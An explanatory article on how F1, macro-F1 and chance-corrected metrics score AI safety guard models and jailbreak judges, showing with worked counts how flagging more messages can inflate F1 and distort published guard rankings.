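# F1 and chance-corrected metrics for scoring AI safety classifiers

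## Safety classifiers and the counts behind their scores

F1 is a score between 0 and 1 for classifiers, programs that sort items into classes. It measures how well a classifier finds the items of one class, such as harmful messages among mostly harmless ones, and most papers on AI safety classifiers use it to rank their systems. Some statisticians and computer scientists think it is a poor choice, and a number of them recommend chance-corrected metrics, which subtract the part of the score a classifier could get by guessing. F1 and the alternatives are all calculated from the same four counts of right and wrong decisions.

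Safety classifiers work alongside large language models, the systems behind chatbots, which generate text in reply to prompts. A guard model labels a prompt, or the response to it, as safe or unsafe. *TWGuard* (Chu, Wang and Huang, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the guard intercepts each prompt before it reaches the language model, and the system blocks the request or shows a warning if the guard labels it unsafe. A second check can run on the response before the user sees it. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) treated the two checks as separate tasks, on the grounds that users mostly ask for things and models mostly provide them.

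For the Qwen Team (2025), in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, a prompt is harmful if it raises a potentially harmful topic or tries to draw out an unsafe reply, and a response is harmful if it delivers harmful information or advice. So a request for bomb-making instructions that meets a polite refusal is a positive on the prompt task and a negative on the response task. ("Positive" here just means an item labelled harmful.)

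Rao, Han and colleagues (2024), in *WILDGUARD*, added a third task, detecting refusals. Their example is the question "How to kill a Python process?", which is about stopping a computer program. A helpful answer and a needless refusal are both harmless, so a harm label cannot distinguish an over-cautious model from a sensible one. They also tested their guard as a live filter around a language model, with 2,000 harmful prompts and 250 harmless ones written in the same adversarial style, using GPT-4 to classify which attacks succeeded. The attack success rate fell from 79.8% to 2.4%, while refusals of harmless prompts rose from 0.0% to 0.4%.

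A jailbreak judge is a classifier that decides whether a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get a language model past its safety training, produced harmful output. Its verdicts are used to calculate the attack success rate, not to block anything. People use this rate to compare models or attacks, so Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) stress in *Balanced Accuracy* that the choice of judge affects every comparison that uses its verdicts.

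*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compares six such judges with human labels, counting both partly and fully successful attacks as positive. Judges can err heavily on one side even when their overall agreement with human labels is high. In *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), an automated judge agreed with human labels on 89.0% of 600 examples, but it missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks and wrongly flagged only 2.3% of the failed attempts.

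### Four counts and the rates they give

Suppose a guard model reads 1,000 messages, of which 100 are harmful. It flags 80 of the harmful messages and 45 of the harmless ones. It therefore misses 20 harmful messages and correctly leaves 855 harmless ones unflagged.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 80 (true positives, TP) | 20 (false negatives, FN) | 100 |
| Harmless | 45 (false positives, FP) | 855 (true negatives, TN) | 900 |
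| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

Every basic rate is one of these numbers divided by another, or a simple combination of them.

| Rate | Meaning | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence (π) | share of all messages that are harmful | 100 / 1,000 | 0.10 |
| Flag rate (b) | share of all messages that the guard flags | 125 / 1,000 | 0.125 |
| Recall, or true positive rate (TPR) | share of harmful messages that the guard flags | 80 / 100 | 0.80 |
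| False positive rate (FPR) | share of harmless messages that the guard flags | 45 / 900 | 0.05 |
| Precision | share of flagged messages that are harmful | 80 / 125 | 0.64 |
| F1 | harmonic mean of precision and recall | 2×80 / (2×80 + 45 + 20) | 0.711 |

Prevalence depends only on the messages, so it would be the same for any guard. Recall and the false positive rate are each calculated from a single row of the first table. Precision combines counts from different rows, which makes it easy to misread. The guard flags only one harmless message in twenty, yet more than a third of its flags are false alarms, because harmless messages outnumber harmful ones nine to one.

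When harmful responses are rare, a small rise in the false positive rate can lower precision sharply. In one test in *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), 6.5% of the 945 responses were harmful. A second version of the testing software produced fifteen more false positives and one more miss, and precision fell from 0.689 to 0.568. These figures imply that false positives rose from 23 to 38 among about 884 harmless responses, so the false positive rate rose only from 2.6% to 4.3%.

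The harmonic mean in F1 is closer to the lower of its two inputs than an ordinary average is, though with 0.64 and 0.80 the difference is small (0.711 against 0.72). F1 also equals the number of messages that were both flagged and harmful, divided by the average of the number flagged and the number harmful. The guard flagged 125 messages, 100 messages were harmful, and 80 were both, so F1 is 80 divided by 112.5, or 0.711. This calculation leaves out the 855 harmless messages that the guard correctly passed, and critics object that a score built this way can rise when a classifier simply flags more.

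In some results tables, "F1" means macro-F1, the unweighted average of F1 for the harmful class and F1 for the harmless class. In the example, the harmless-class F1 is 2×855 / (2×855 + 45 + 20) = 0.963, so macro-F1 is 0.837, much higher than the harmful-class F1 for the same decisions. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* uses separate names for the two metrics. It reports recall on test sets made up only of attacks, because false alarms are impossible without harmless items.

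Published papers seldom print all four counts, but a reader can often recover them. Chu and colleagues tested Llama-Guard-3-8B on 665 Taiwanese prompts, 20% of them harmful, and reported 14 false positives and 58 false negatives. The model therefore caught 75 of the 133 harmful prompts and passed 518 of the 532 harmless ones. Recall is then 75/133 = 0.564, precision is 75/89 = 0.843 and F1 is 150/222 = 0.676, which matches their table.

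Whether an item counts as "harmful" depends on who labelled it. Three people judged each item in WildGuardTest, the test set that Rao and colleagues built, and the majority decided. Their agreement on Fleiss' kappa (1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement no better than chance) was 0.55 for prompt harm and 0.50 for response harm. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a test set that also covers the reasoning text some models generate before they answer, took most of its labels from a vote of three language models. Some of the "false positives" in any real table are presumably mistakes in the labels rather than errors by the classifier.

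### Thresholds and operating points

Most classifiers first compute a score for each item, such as an estimated probability that it is harmful, and then flag every item whose score reaches a threshold. Christen, Hand and Kirielle (2023) explain in *A Review of the F-Measure* that a threshold is necessary when some messages have not arrived yet, because flagging the top tenth would require ranking the complete set.

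Lowering the threshold can only add flags, so recall and the false positive rate each rise or stay the same. The pair of rates at a given threshold is the classifier's operating point, which in the example is a recall of 0.80 at a false positive rate of 0.05. Plotting the pairs for every threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve.

*VoiceSHIELD-Small* (2026) reports several points from such a sweep for a guard on spoken input. At a threshold of 0.10, the guard caught 98.45% of the malicious recordings and flagged 0.45% of the harmless ones. At 0.70, it caught 94.44% and flagged none of the harmless ones. The guard's developers used F1 to choose the operating point as well as to describe it, setting the default threshold to 0.2 because that value gave the highest F1 on separate validation data.

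The same thing can happen with *FlexGuard* (2026), a guard that gives each item a risk score from 0 to 100. Its developers suggest thresholds of 20, 40 and 60 for strict, moderate and loose policies. If an operator has some labelled examples, *FlexGuard* instead searches for the threshold with the highest F1, unless the operator picks another target. *BanglaVeilGuard* (2026) is simpler, with one classifier and two thresholds for its unsafe score: 0.43 for the experiments and 0.35 for users who want higher recall.

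Many guard models are themselves language models, and they answer with a word. Llama Guard begins its output with "safe" or "unsafe", each a single token (the unit in which a language model generates text). The model computes a probability for that token, and Inan and colleagues use it as a score. Chu and colleagues write out the conversion. If $p$ is the probability of the token that the model produced, the harm score is

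$$\hat{p} = \begin{cases} p & \text{if the token is "unsafe"} \\ 1-p & \text{if the token is "safe"} \end{cases}$$

A message that the guard labels safe with probability 0.9 gets a harm score of 0.1. Using the guard's label directly amounts to flagging messages that score above about 0.5. An operator who wants a stricter guard could flag everything above 0.05 instead.

This requires access to the probabilities. Inan and colleagues had no probabilities for GPT-4 or for Microsoft's Azure content-safety service, which returns a whole-number severity from 0 to 6.

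Other guards, such as Qwen3Guard, have modes. Qwen3Guard has a third label, "controversial", which strict mode counts as unsafe and loose mode counts as safe, so it has only two operating points. Chu and colleagues found that strict mode tripled the false positive rate on the Taiwanese prompts, to 0.039. A guard's F1 depends on both the mode and the test set. On Aegis, the largest version in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* scores 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode (guard papers usually multiply F1 by 100). On ToxicChat, a collection of real user prompts, it scores higher in loose mode, with 82.8 against 68.9 in strict mode.

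### From document search to guard models

F1 comes from research on searching document collections. Christen and colleagues trace it to *Information Retrieval*, a 1979 book by C. J. van Rijsbergen. Powers (2015), in *What the F-measure doesn't measure*, dates the idea to a 1974 paper by the same author. Van Rijsbergen wanted a single number for the effectiveness of a search, and combined precision $P$ and recall $R$ as

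$$E = 1 - \frac{1}{\frac{\alpha}{P} + \frac{1-\alpha}{R}}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{1}{\beta^2+1}$$

where $\beta$ is how many times as much the user cares about recall as about precision. Lower $E$ is better. With $\beta = 1$, $\alpha$ is one half and $1 - E$ becomes $2PR/(P+R)$, which is F1.

In 1992 Nancy Chinchor proposed the F-measure for the fourth Message Understanding Conference (MUC), a competition in extracting facts from text. According to a recollection that Christen and colleagues quote, the name was an accident, because the organisers took the letter F from a different function in van Rijsbergen's book. Powers credits MUC and the TREC competitions in document search with making the measure popular.

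Leaving out the true negatives makes sense for search, because a collection may hold millions of irrelevant documents and no user cares how many of them the engine correctly failed to return. A guard model's true negatives do matter to users, because they are ordinary people's requests that the model correctly allowed.

In early work on guard models, Inan and colleagues followed earlier work at OpenAI and used the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarizes precision across all thresholds. They reported precision, recall and F1 at a single threshold only for GPT-4 and Azure. Half a year later, Rao and colleagues assembled ten public test sets plus their own WildGuardTest and reported F1 for everything. Their tables compared GPT-4 with many open classifiers and even a keyword list, which F1 probably made easier because it needs only labels.

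Later papers adopted the test suite and, with it, F1. The Qwen Team say they generally follow WildGuard's settings for English. *ConsisGuard* (2026) reports F1 on ten prompt and response sets, nearly all from the same suite. The response table in *HaloGuard 2.0* (November 2026) lists WildGuard at 86.3, 64.2, 84.4 and 94.7 on four of the sets, the same figures that Rao and colleagues reported in 2024. Researchers who dropped F1 would have to rerun every older guard to compare results. Christen and colleagues found the same habit in other fields, where papers justify F1 by its use in previous work or give no reason.

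Two papers from 2026 do give reasons. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) use F1 as the "core metric" for *CHILLGuard*, a guard for Chinese text, because accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, can mislead when one class is rare. They are right about accuracy. The guard in the example above has an accuracy of 0.935, but one that flagged nothing would still get 0.90. They also claim that F1 "prioritizes the practical goal of minimizing both false negatives and false positives". F1 counts both kinds of error, but it weighs false positives against the harmful messages caught, not the harmless ones passed.

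Wu and colleagues call F1 "a reliable indicator of safety judgment correctness" and say that a high value means a guard blocks unsafe content while letting safe content through. Their own results give reason to doubt this. On prompts, LlamaGuard-4 scores 66.5 and ShieldGemma-9B, a guard from Google, scores 60.5, which suggests only a modest difference in quality. But the false positive and false negative rates they also plot show that the guards have opposite faults, with LlamaGuard-4 mostly missing harmful content and ShieldGemma-9B mostly blocking harmless content.

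## Why flagging more messages can raise F1

Powers lists seven flaws in F1, and two of them directly affect rankings of guard models. F1 leaves out the harmless messages that a guard correctly passes, and it gives credit for guessing. Powers calls the credit for guessing "bias" and considers it the most serious flaw. Some of his other complaints matter less here. For example, 1 − F1 is not a proper distance because it can violate the triangle inequality, but this is a problem for grouping documents by similarity, not for ranking classifiers.

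### True negatives

The guard in the earlier example caught 80 of 100 harmful messages and wrongly flagged 45 of 900 harmless ones. Suppose a tester adds 9,000 harmless messages and the guard passes them all. Its false positive rate falls from 5% to under 0.5%, but F1 is still 0.711 because the formula doesn't include true negatives. If the tester instead removes 850 of the harmless messages that the guard passed, the guard wrongly flags 45 of the 50 that remain. Its false positive rate is then 90%, and F1 is still 0.711.

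A defender of F1 can reply that all the guards in a results table are normally scored on the same messages, so the numbers of harmful and harmless items do not change. In *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014) point out that only two of the four counts can then vary independently. Every extra false positive means one fewer true negative, and F1 falls, as it should. A reader who knows precision, recall and the make-up of the test set can usually recover all four counts.

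Powers answers that this fails when a guard catches nothing. Precision and recall are then both zero, whether the guard wrongly flagged one harmless message or all of them. Close to that point, small rounding errors in the rates become large errors in the counts. This is true but rarely important, since few people publish a guard that catches nothing. He also objects that true negatives enter the score only indirectly, and here he has a stronger case. Powers (2020), in *Evaluation*, rewrites F1 in terms of the two rates:

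$$F_1 = \frac{2\,\text{TPR}}{\text{TPR} + c\,\text{FPR} + 1}, \qquad c = \frac{1-\pi}{\pi}$$

Here $c$ is the number of harmless messages per harmful one. The defender is right that F1 on any one test set depends on the false positive rate, but the weight on that rate, $c$, depends on the mix of messages the test's builders happened to collect. It is 9 if 10% of the messages are harmful and 0.25 if 80% are. In the second case, a guard can wrongly flag a large share of the harmless messages and its F1 will drop very little.

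*What Is the Optimal Ranking Score Between Precision and Recall?* (2025) cites a "skew-insensitive" version of F1 that sets $c$ to 1, as if half the messages in every test set were harmful. This makes scores from different test sets easier to compare, but a guard that flags everything still scores 2/3.

Guards that behave very differently can have the same F1, even on a single test set. Christen and colleagues give an example of two classifiers that both have an F1 of 0.769 on 300 positive and 700 negative items. One catches 195 positives with 12 false alarms, for a precision of 0.942 and a recall of 0.650. The other catches 280 positives with 148 false alarms, for a precision of 0.654 and a recall of 0.933.

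### Credit for guessing

Powers (2015) came across the second flaw in software that labels words by part of speech. The word "water" is a noun about 90% of the time and a verb about 10%. *Evaluation Evaluation* reports that developers raised F1 by making the software answer "noun" every time. With nouns as the positive class, this gives 100% recall and 90% precision, so F1 is 0.947.

Suppose a tagger uses the surrounding words and gets 90% of the nouns and 90% of the verbs right. In 100 occurrences of "water", it finds 81 of the 90 nouns and mistakes one of the 10 verbs for a noun. Its F1 is 162/172, or 0.942, which is lower than the F1 of software that cannot distinguish nouns from verbs.

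A short calculation gives the credit for guessing in general. Suppose a guard flags each message with probability $b$ without reading it. Out of $N$ messages, $\pi N$ are harmful, the guard flags about $bN$, and about $\pi b N$ are both. F1 is the number that are both, divided by the average of the number flagged and the number harmful:

$$F_1 = \frac{\pi b N}{\tfrac{1}{2}(\pi N + bN)} = \frac{2\pi b}{\pi + b}$$

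This is the harmonic mean of $\pi$ and $b$, which makes sense, because random flagging has a precision of $\pi$ and a recall of $b$. Its slope as $b$ increases is $2\pi^2/(\pi+b)^2$. That is always positive, so more random flags always mean a higher expected score. The maximum comes when the guard flags everything, and equals $2\pi/(1+\pi)$. (In *What the F-measure doesn't measure*, Powers gives the flag-everything F1 as the prevalence itself. That is the precision, and his own formula gives the higher figure.)

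The table shows the result at four prevalences. The last column shows the example guard's F1, with recall held at 0.80 and the false positive rate at 0.05.

| Prevalence | Random, flags 10% | Random, flags 50% | Flags everything | Example guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.018 | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.237 |
| 10% | 0.100 | 0.167 | 0.182 | 0.711 |
| 50% | 0.167 | 0.500 | 0.667 | 0.865 |
| 80% | 0.178 | 0.615 | 0.889 | 0.883 |

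The flaw is slight when harm is rare, because guessing then yields an F1 near zero, but it is severe when most of the test set is harmful. The example guard catches four fifths of harmful messages and flags only one harmless message in twenty, yet at 80% prevalence it has a lower F1 than a guard that flags every message.

Chicco and Jurman (2020), in *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score*, constructed six medical examples, including three in which the classifier called nearly every patient sick. In those three, F1 fell with the share of patients who were sick, from 0.95 when 91% were sick to 0.66 when half were and 0.17 when 10% were. Real data sets often fall between these extremes. Christen and colleagues used three standard ones with 30% to 35% positives, on which flagging everything gives an F1 of 0.46 to 0.52.

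The baseline for F1 should therefore be the score from flagging everything. *MoVa* (2025), a study of classifiers for moral values in text, instead uses a random baseline that flags at the prevalence rate, so its F1 equals the prevalence. For the label "liberty", that baseline scores 0.19, while flagging everything would score 0.32.

### When one more flag raises the score

Real guards do not flag at random, but the same incentive affects where their developers set the threshold. Let $T$ be the number of harmful messages caught so far, and let $S$ be the number flagged plus the number harmful, so that $F = 2T/S$. Now the guard flags one more message, which is harmful with probability $p$. $S$ goes up by exactly one, and $T$ goes up by $p$ on average. The expected score rises if

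$$\frac{2(T+p)}{S+1} > \frac{2T}{S} \iff pS > T \iff p > \frac{T}{S} = \frac{F}{2}$$

So flagging another message helps whenever its chance of being harmful is more than half the current F1. Lipton and colleagues prove more generally that if a guard's scores are accurate probabilities, the threshold that gives the highest F1 is exactly half of that F1. Since F1 cannot exceed 1, this threshold is never above 0.5.

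For the example guard, $F/2$ is 0.356. Suppose its operator lowers the threshold and the guard flags ten more messages, four of them harmful. F1 rises from 0.711 to 0.715, although most of the new flags are false alarms.

Some operators would accept that trade. But the threshold that maximizes F1 depends on how good the guard is, whereas in ordinary decision theory, as Lipton and colleagues note, the threshold depends on how bad each kind of error is. To maximize F1, a guard whose best F1 is 0.9 should flag messages above a probability of 0.45, while one that can only reach 0.4 should block more doubtful messages too, flagging everything above 0.20. A tool like FlexGuard, which can search for the threshold with the highest F1, will therefore tend to choose a lower one on data it classifies less accurately, at least if its scores behave like probabilities.

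The best decision on one message also depends on the other messages in the batch. Lipton and colleagues give the example of an item with a 10% chance of being positive. If no other item in the batch has a higher chance, it is best to flag it. If the batch is large and every other item has a 50% chance, the best possible F1 is close to 2/3 and the threshold for flagging is close to 1/3, so the 10% item should not be flagged.

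In the extreme case, a classifier has no information and gives every message the same probability of harm, $\pi$. If it flags a share $b$ of them, half its F1 is $\pi b/(\pi+b)$, which is always less than $\pi$. Flagging another message therefore always raises F1, so to maximize F1 the classifier should flag everything, however rare harm is.

Lipton and colleagues saw this happen in practice. They trained a system to tag biomedical articles with terms from a list of 26,853, and set a separate threshold for each term to maximize the average F1 across terms. The system had lost the rare words that would have identified some rare topics, and it assigned several of those topics, including "Platypus", to more than a third of the test articles. The best F1 for "Platypus" was 0.00047, and the threshold was half of that, as the rule predicts. Nobody would deploy a single classifier with that score,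 but it was easy to miss in an average over thousands of labels.

The rule applies to expected scores, but a threshold search on a limited sample can lead to flagging too few messages. If positives are rare enough, a very high threshold may catch one by luck and give a higher F1 than flagging everything. In simulations with an uninformative classifier and a million examples per run, Lipton and colleagues found that the chosen thresholds went from flagging nearly everything to flagging nearly nothing as positives became rarer.

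Christen and colleagues give a more ordinary example. They ran four common types of classifier on two moderately hard data sets, one on credit risk and one on diabetes. The highest F1 came at thresholds of around 0.25, below the usual default of 0.5, and recall there was much higher than precision. They warn that users may not want this outcome.

### Changing the weight on recall

F-beta is the general form of F1, with van Rijsbergen's $\beta$ left free to favour recall or precision. In terms of counts,

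$$F_\beta = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,TP}{(1+\beta^2)\,TP + FP + \beta^2 FN}$$

$F_\beta$ equals precision when $\beta = 0$ and approaches recall as $\beta$ grows. According to the title of *What Is the Optimal Ranking Score Between Precision and Recall?*, the best compromise for ranking is rarely F1. Changing $\beta$ does not remove the credit for guessing, though. Powers argues that always answering "noun" gives a precision of 90% and a recall of 100%, and every weighted average of the two lies between 90% and 100%.

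For $F_\beta$, the formula for random flagging becomes $(1+\beta^2)\pi b/(\beta^2\pi + b)$, which still rises with $b$ for any $\beta$ above zero. On a test set that is half harmful, flagging everything scores 0.556 with $\beta = 0.5$, 0.667 with $\beta = 1$ and 0.833 with $\beta = 2$. The F/2 rule becomes $p > F_\beta/(1+\beta^2)$, under which an uninformative classifier should still flag everything.

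A low $\beta$ reduces the damage. At 80% prevalence and $\beta = 0.5$, the example guard again beats flagging everything, by 0.941 to 0.833. Random flagging stops raising the score only at $\beta = 0$, where the score is just precision. Precision alone is a poor target because a guard can reach 100% by flagging only the one message it is most confident about.

Christen and colleagues object to these weights for a different reason. They argue that the relative importance of precision and recall should depend on the task and not on the classifier being tested. F1 can also be written as a weighted average, $wR + (1-w)P$, where $w$ is the number of harmful messages divided by the sum of the number harmful and the number flagged. The weight on recall is therefore 0.44 for the example guard, which flags 125 messages, and would be 0.25 for a guard that flagged 300. Christen and colleagues compare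 this to measuring with an elastic ruler. The weights in F-beta also change with the number of messages flagged.

One proposed remedy is to set each classifier's threshold so that they all flag the same number of messages. The weights and the credit for guessing are then the same for every classifier. F1 ranks the classifiers by how many positives they catch, which is hard to object to. But a reader cannot do this with a published table of F1 scores, because each classifier flagged a different number of messages.

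### Swapping the classes and averaging them

"Harmful" is the positive class only by convention. If a developer makes "safe" the positive class, the incentive reverses, and the best guess is to pass every message. On the test set with 10% harmful messages, a guard that never flags anything would have an F1 of 0.947 for the safe class, barely below the example guard's 0.963. With this choice, the flaw is severe on this test set, although it was slight when "harmful" was the positive class.

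Lipton and colleagues note that the two scores can differ by any amount, and consider this a problem wherever both kinds of error are serious. They mention that F1 is used in classifying tumours as benign or malignant.

Macro-F1, the average of the two scores, avoids having to choose a positive class. It also limits what guessing can earn. Opitz, in *From Bias and Prevalence to Macro F1, Kappa, and MCC*, shows that random guessing cannot score above $1/n$ with $n$ classes, which is 0.5 for a guard. With two classes the proof is short. The harmful-class score is the harmonic mean of $\pi$ and $b$, and the safe-class score is the harmonic mean of $1-\pi$ and $1-b$. A harmonic mean is never larger than the ordinary mean, so the two scores add up to at most

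$$\frac{\pi+b}{2} + \frac{(1-\pi)+(1-b)}{2} = 1$$

and their average is at most 0.5. The guard reaches that maximum only if $b = \pi$, that is, if it flags at exactly the rate at which harm occurs.

Macro-F1 fixes the worst result in the table above. At 80% prevalence, flagging everything has a macro-F1 of 0.444, and the example guard has 0.787. But macro-F1 still depends somewhat on the flag rate. At 10% prevalence, a guard that flags nothing gets 0.474 and one that flags everything gets 0.091, though neither uses any information about the messages. A macro-F1 of around 0.5 can also look respectable to readers who don't know that guessing can achieve it.

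Readers also have to check which average a paper uses. In *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, Opitz and Burst (2019) found two formulas called macro F1. One averages the F1 scores of the classes, as above. The other averages precision and recall separately over the classes, then takes the harmonic mean of the two. They found the second formula too generous to classifiers that heavily favour one class. If a guard reads 10,000 messages, 100 of them harmful, and flags only one message, which is harmful, the first formula gives 0.507 and the second gives 0.670.

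Weighted F1 averages the F1 scores of the classes, weighting each by the size of its class. Opitz (2024) shows in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* that it has no such limit on the score from guessing. At 80% prevalence, flagging every message gives a weighted F1 of 0.711.

Researchers seldom explain their choice among these metrics. Opitz reviewed 42 overview papers from SemEval, an annual series of language-processing contests. Macro-F1 was the most common metric, and only about one paper in nine gave a sensible argument for its choice. The organisers of OffensEval, a 2019 contest in detecting offensive posts on social media, chose macro-F1 because of the "strong imbalance" between class sizes. Imbalance is a reason to avoid accuracy, but it does not explain why macro-F1 is the right replacement.

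### Where F1 makes sense

There is a good argument for using F1 in document search, where users do not care about the irrelevant documents that the engine left out, and often nobody knows how many there are. Christen and colleagues argue that adding more of these documents to the collection should not change the engine's score, and it does not change F1.

Guessing is not a concern in search either. If one document in 100,000 is relevant, returning the whole collection gives an F1 of 0.00002. According to Powers, van Rijsbergen reviewed methods that dealt with bias and chance when he developed the measure, and decided that the extra complexity was not worth it for document search. That was reasonable, given how rare relevant documents are. Powers accepts that F1 is "not unreasonable" for people interested in only one class, although he thinks something better is always available.

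Christen and colleagues would allow F1 only where there is clear evidence that errors on one class do not matter. They give cancer screening as a counterexample, because its main aim is to find people who are ill, but it is also very important to healthy people not to be wrongly identified as ill. Guard models are closer to screening than to search, because a false alarm blocks someone's legitimate request. Every harmless message in their test sets is also labeled, so developers can count the true negatives without extra work.

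The defence of F1 is stronger for a guard on live traffic, if harmful messages are rare there. Guessing would then score close to zero, and an operator could use precision to see what share of the blocked messages were harmful. Whether the defence also holds for published rankings depends on how much of each test set is harmful.

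## How far the problem affects published guard-model scores

In an appendix, Rao and colleagues list the number of harmful and harmless items in each set of the test suite that most later guard papers reuse. These counts give the F1 score of a guard that flags everything, which is 2π/(1+π), where π is the share of harmful items. No guard near the top of the published tables earned its score by flagging everything, but several well-known guards score below that baseline on some sets. Under some common ways of averaging, flagging more items also raises a guard's score by more than the gap between neighbouring guards.

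### Prompt test sets

ToxicChat contains requests that real users typed into an online demo. The OpenAI Moderation set covers eight kinds of harm, including hate and self-harm. Aegis has prompts from an earlier collection about harmlessness. WildGuardTest mixes plain requests with adversarial ones. SimpleSafetyTests and HarmBench contain only harmful prompts.

The table gives F1 multiplied by 100. The last two columns are calculated from the counts, and the final one is for a hypothetical guard with a recall of 0.90 and a false positive rate of 0.10 on every set.

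| Prompt set | Harmful prompts | Share | Flags everything | Invented guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 362 of 2,853 | 12.7% | 22.5 | 69.5 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 522 of 1,680 | 31.1% | 47.4 | 84.8 |
| WildGuardTest | 810 of 1,756 | 46.1% | 63.1 | 89.3 |
| Aegis | 233 of 359 | 64.9% | 78.7 | 92.1 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100 of 100 | 100% | 100 | 94.7 |
| HarmBench | 239 of 239 | 100% | 100 | 94.7 |

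(For WildGuardTest, a breakdown by type of harm in the same paper adds up to 754 harmful prompts out of 1,699, which would lower the flag-everything score to 61.5.)

The invented guard is equally good on every set, yet its F1 ranges from 69.5 to 94.7. Real guards show a similar pattern. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which presents a guard for prompts, calls ToxicChat the hardest of its seven sets and attributes the difficulty to the overlap between harmless and abusive phrasing in conversation. That overlap may contribute, but so does the ratio of harmless to harmful prompts. ToxicChat has 362 harmful prompts and almost seven times as many harmless ones, so each percentage point of false positive rate adds about 25 false alarms. On Aegis, which has 233 harmful prompts, a percentage point adds only one or two.

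The credit for guessing is therefore a minor problem on ToxicChat and a serious one on Aegis. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* compares its models with seven other guards, and four of the seven score below the flag-everything score of 78.7 on Aegis: two versions of Meta's LlamaGuard (71.5 and 67.8) and two sizes of Google's ShieldGemma (70.3 and 69.0). On ToxicChat, all seven score far above the flag-everything score, and the lowest is 51.3.

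A low F1 on a mostly harmful set often means that a guard flags too few prompts in that set, and a reader cannot tell from the score whether the guard can distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones. OpenAI's moderation service has the lowest average F1 in the prompt table of Rao and colleagues, at 41.8 over five sets, whereas flagging every prompt would average 69.7. The service scores 79.0 on OpenAI's own set but only 9.6 on HarmBench.

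### Test sets with only harmful prompts

If a set has no harmless prompts, false positives are impossible and precision is always 100%. F1 then depends only on recall, $R$:

$$F_1 = \frac{2R}{1+R}, \qquad R = \frac{F_1}{2-F_1}$$

The second formula recovers recall from the published score. The moderation service's 9.6 on HarmBench means it caught 12 of the 239 prompts. ShieldGemma-27B scores 57.3 on the same set, so it caught 96. F1 makes these results look better than they are, since a guard that catches half of the harmful prompts scores 67. It also reduces the differences between high scores. On SimpleSafetyTests, the first missed prompt out of 100 lowers the score by only half a point.

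Both sets were built to test language models, not guards, but a guard's recall on harmful prompts is still worth knowing. The problem arises when a paper averages these scores with the others. In the usual seven-set average (the six above plus Aegis 2.0), two sevenths of the weight goes to sets on which flagging more prompts can never lower the score. The next table shows how the average changes without these two sets. The scores come from *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* and *HaloGuard 1.0*, and the last column is calculated from them.

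| Guard | SimpleSafetyTests | HarmBench | Seven-set average | Average of the other five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaloGuard 1.0-4B | 100.0 | 99.2 | 92.1 | 89.1 |
| HaloGuard 1.0-0.8B | 100.0 | 98.7 | 90.9 | 87.5 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen-7B | 100.0 | 98.7 | 87.0 | 82.1 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B, strict | 99.5 | 100.0 | 86.2 | 80.8 |
| WildGuard-7B | 99.5 | 98.9 | 85.8 | 80.4 |
| NemoGuard-8B | 98.5 | 75.2 | 82.9 | 81.3 |
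| LlamaGuard4-12B | 98.0 | 97.2 | 75.9 | 67.2 |
| ShieldGemma-27B | 84.4 | 57.3 | 70.0 | 69.7 |

The top three keep their places. Below them, NemoGuard, a guard from Nvidia, moves from 3.3 points behind Qwen3Guard-8B to half a point ahead, and ShieldGemma-27B moves from almost six points behind LlamaGuard4 to 2.5 points ahead. NemoGuard missed about 40% of the HarmBench prompts, which should matter to an operator worried about such prompts. But the seven-set average counts that failure in full, while NemoGuard can't earn credit for passing harmless prompts on the sets that contain only harmful ones.

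Flagging every prompt would score nearly as well as ShieldGemma-27B on the six sets with known counts, averaging 68.6 against 69.7. If 40% to 60% of the prompts in Aegis 2.0, the seventh set, are harmful, flagging everything would score between 57 and 75 on that set and average between 67 and 70 across all seven.

The harmful-only sets have also influenced how developers design their guards. Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues (2026), in *GLiGuard*, built a small guard that simultaneously predicts whether a prompt is safe, which of 14 kinds of harm it involves, and which jailbreak strategy it uses, if any. They then tested whether a predicted kind of harm should override a "safe" verdict, a rule that can only add flags.

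| Rule | OpenAI Moderation | Aegis 2.0 | WildGuardTest | SimpleSafetyTests | HarmBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety prediction only | 73.0 | 85.7 | 87.4 | 93.4 | 95.8 | 87.0 |
| Also flag if any harm type is predicted | 69.0 | 85.2 | 87.5 | 97.7 | 99.0 | 87.7 |

Zaratiana and colleagues adopted the rule because it raised average F1 by 0.7 points. The whole gain came from the two sets that contain only harmful prompts, where false alarms cannot occur. On the three sets that include harmless prompts, the average fell from 82.0 to 80.6. The rise in average F1 is therefore not evidence that the guard became better at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones, though the rule may still suit someone who cares mainly about missing harmful prompts.

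### Response test sets

For responses, the harmful shares are less extreme but harder to establish. *HaloGuard 2.0* lists the unsafe share of each of its six sets. At those shares, a guard that flags everything would have an F1 score of 66.7 on HarmBench, 71.1 on SafeRLHF, 72.9 on BeaverTails, 65.3 on Aegis 2.0, 29.8 on XSTest and 28.6 on WildGuardTest, for an average of 55.7. On SafeRLHF, the best score that the paper copies from earlier work is 70.5, for Qwen3Guard-8B, so every older guard appears to score lower there than one that flags everything.

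That comparison is slightly unfair, because the older scores seem to come from a different sample. *HaloGuard 2.0* used 5,978 responses from SafeRLHF, 55.2% of them unsafe. Rao and colleagues used 1,000 safe and 1,000 unsafe responses, so flagging everything gives an F1 of 66.7. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* generally follows their settings and reports the same WildGuard score on this set, 64.2. So 66.7 is very likely the right baseline for the older scores, and Qwen3Guard-8B is 3.8 points above it.

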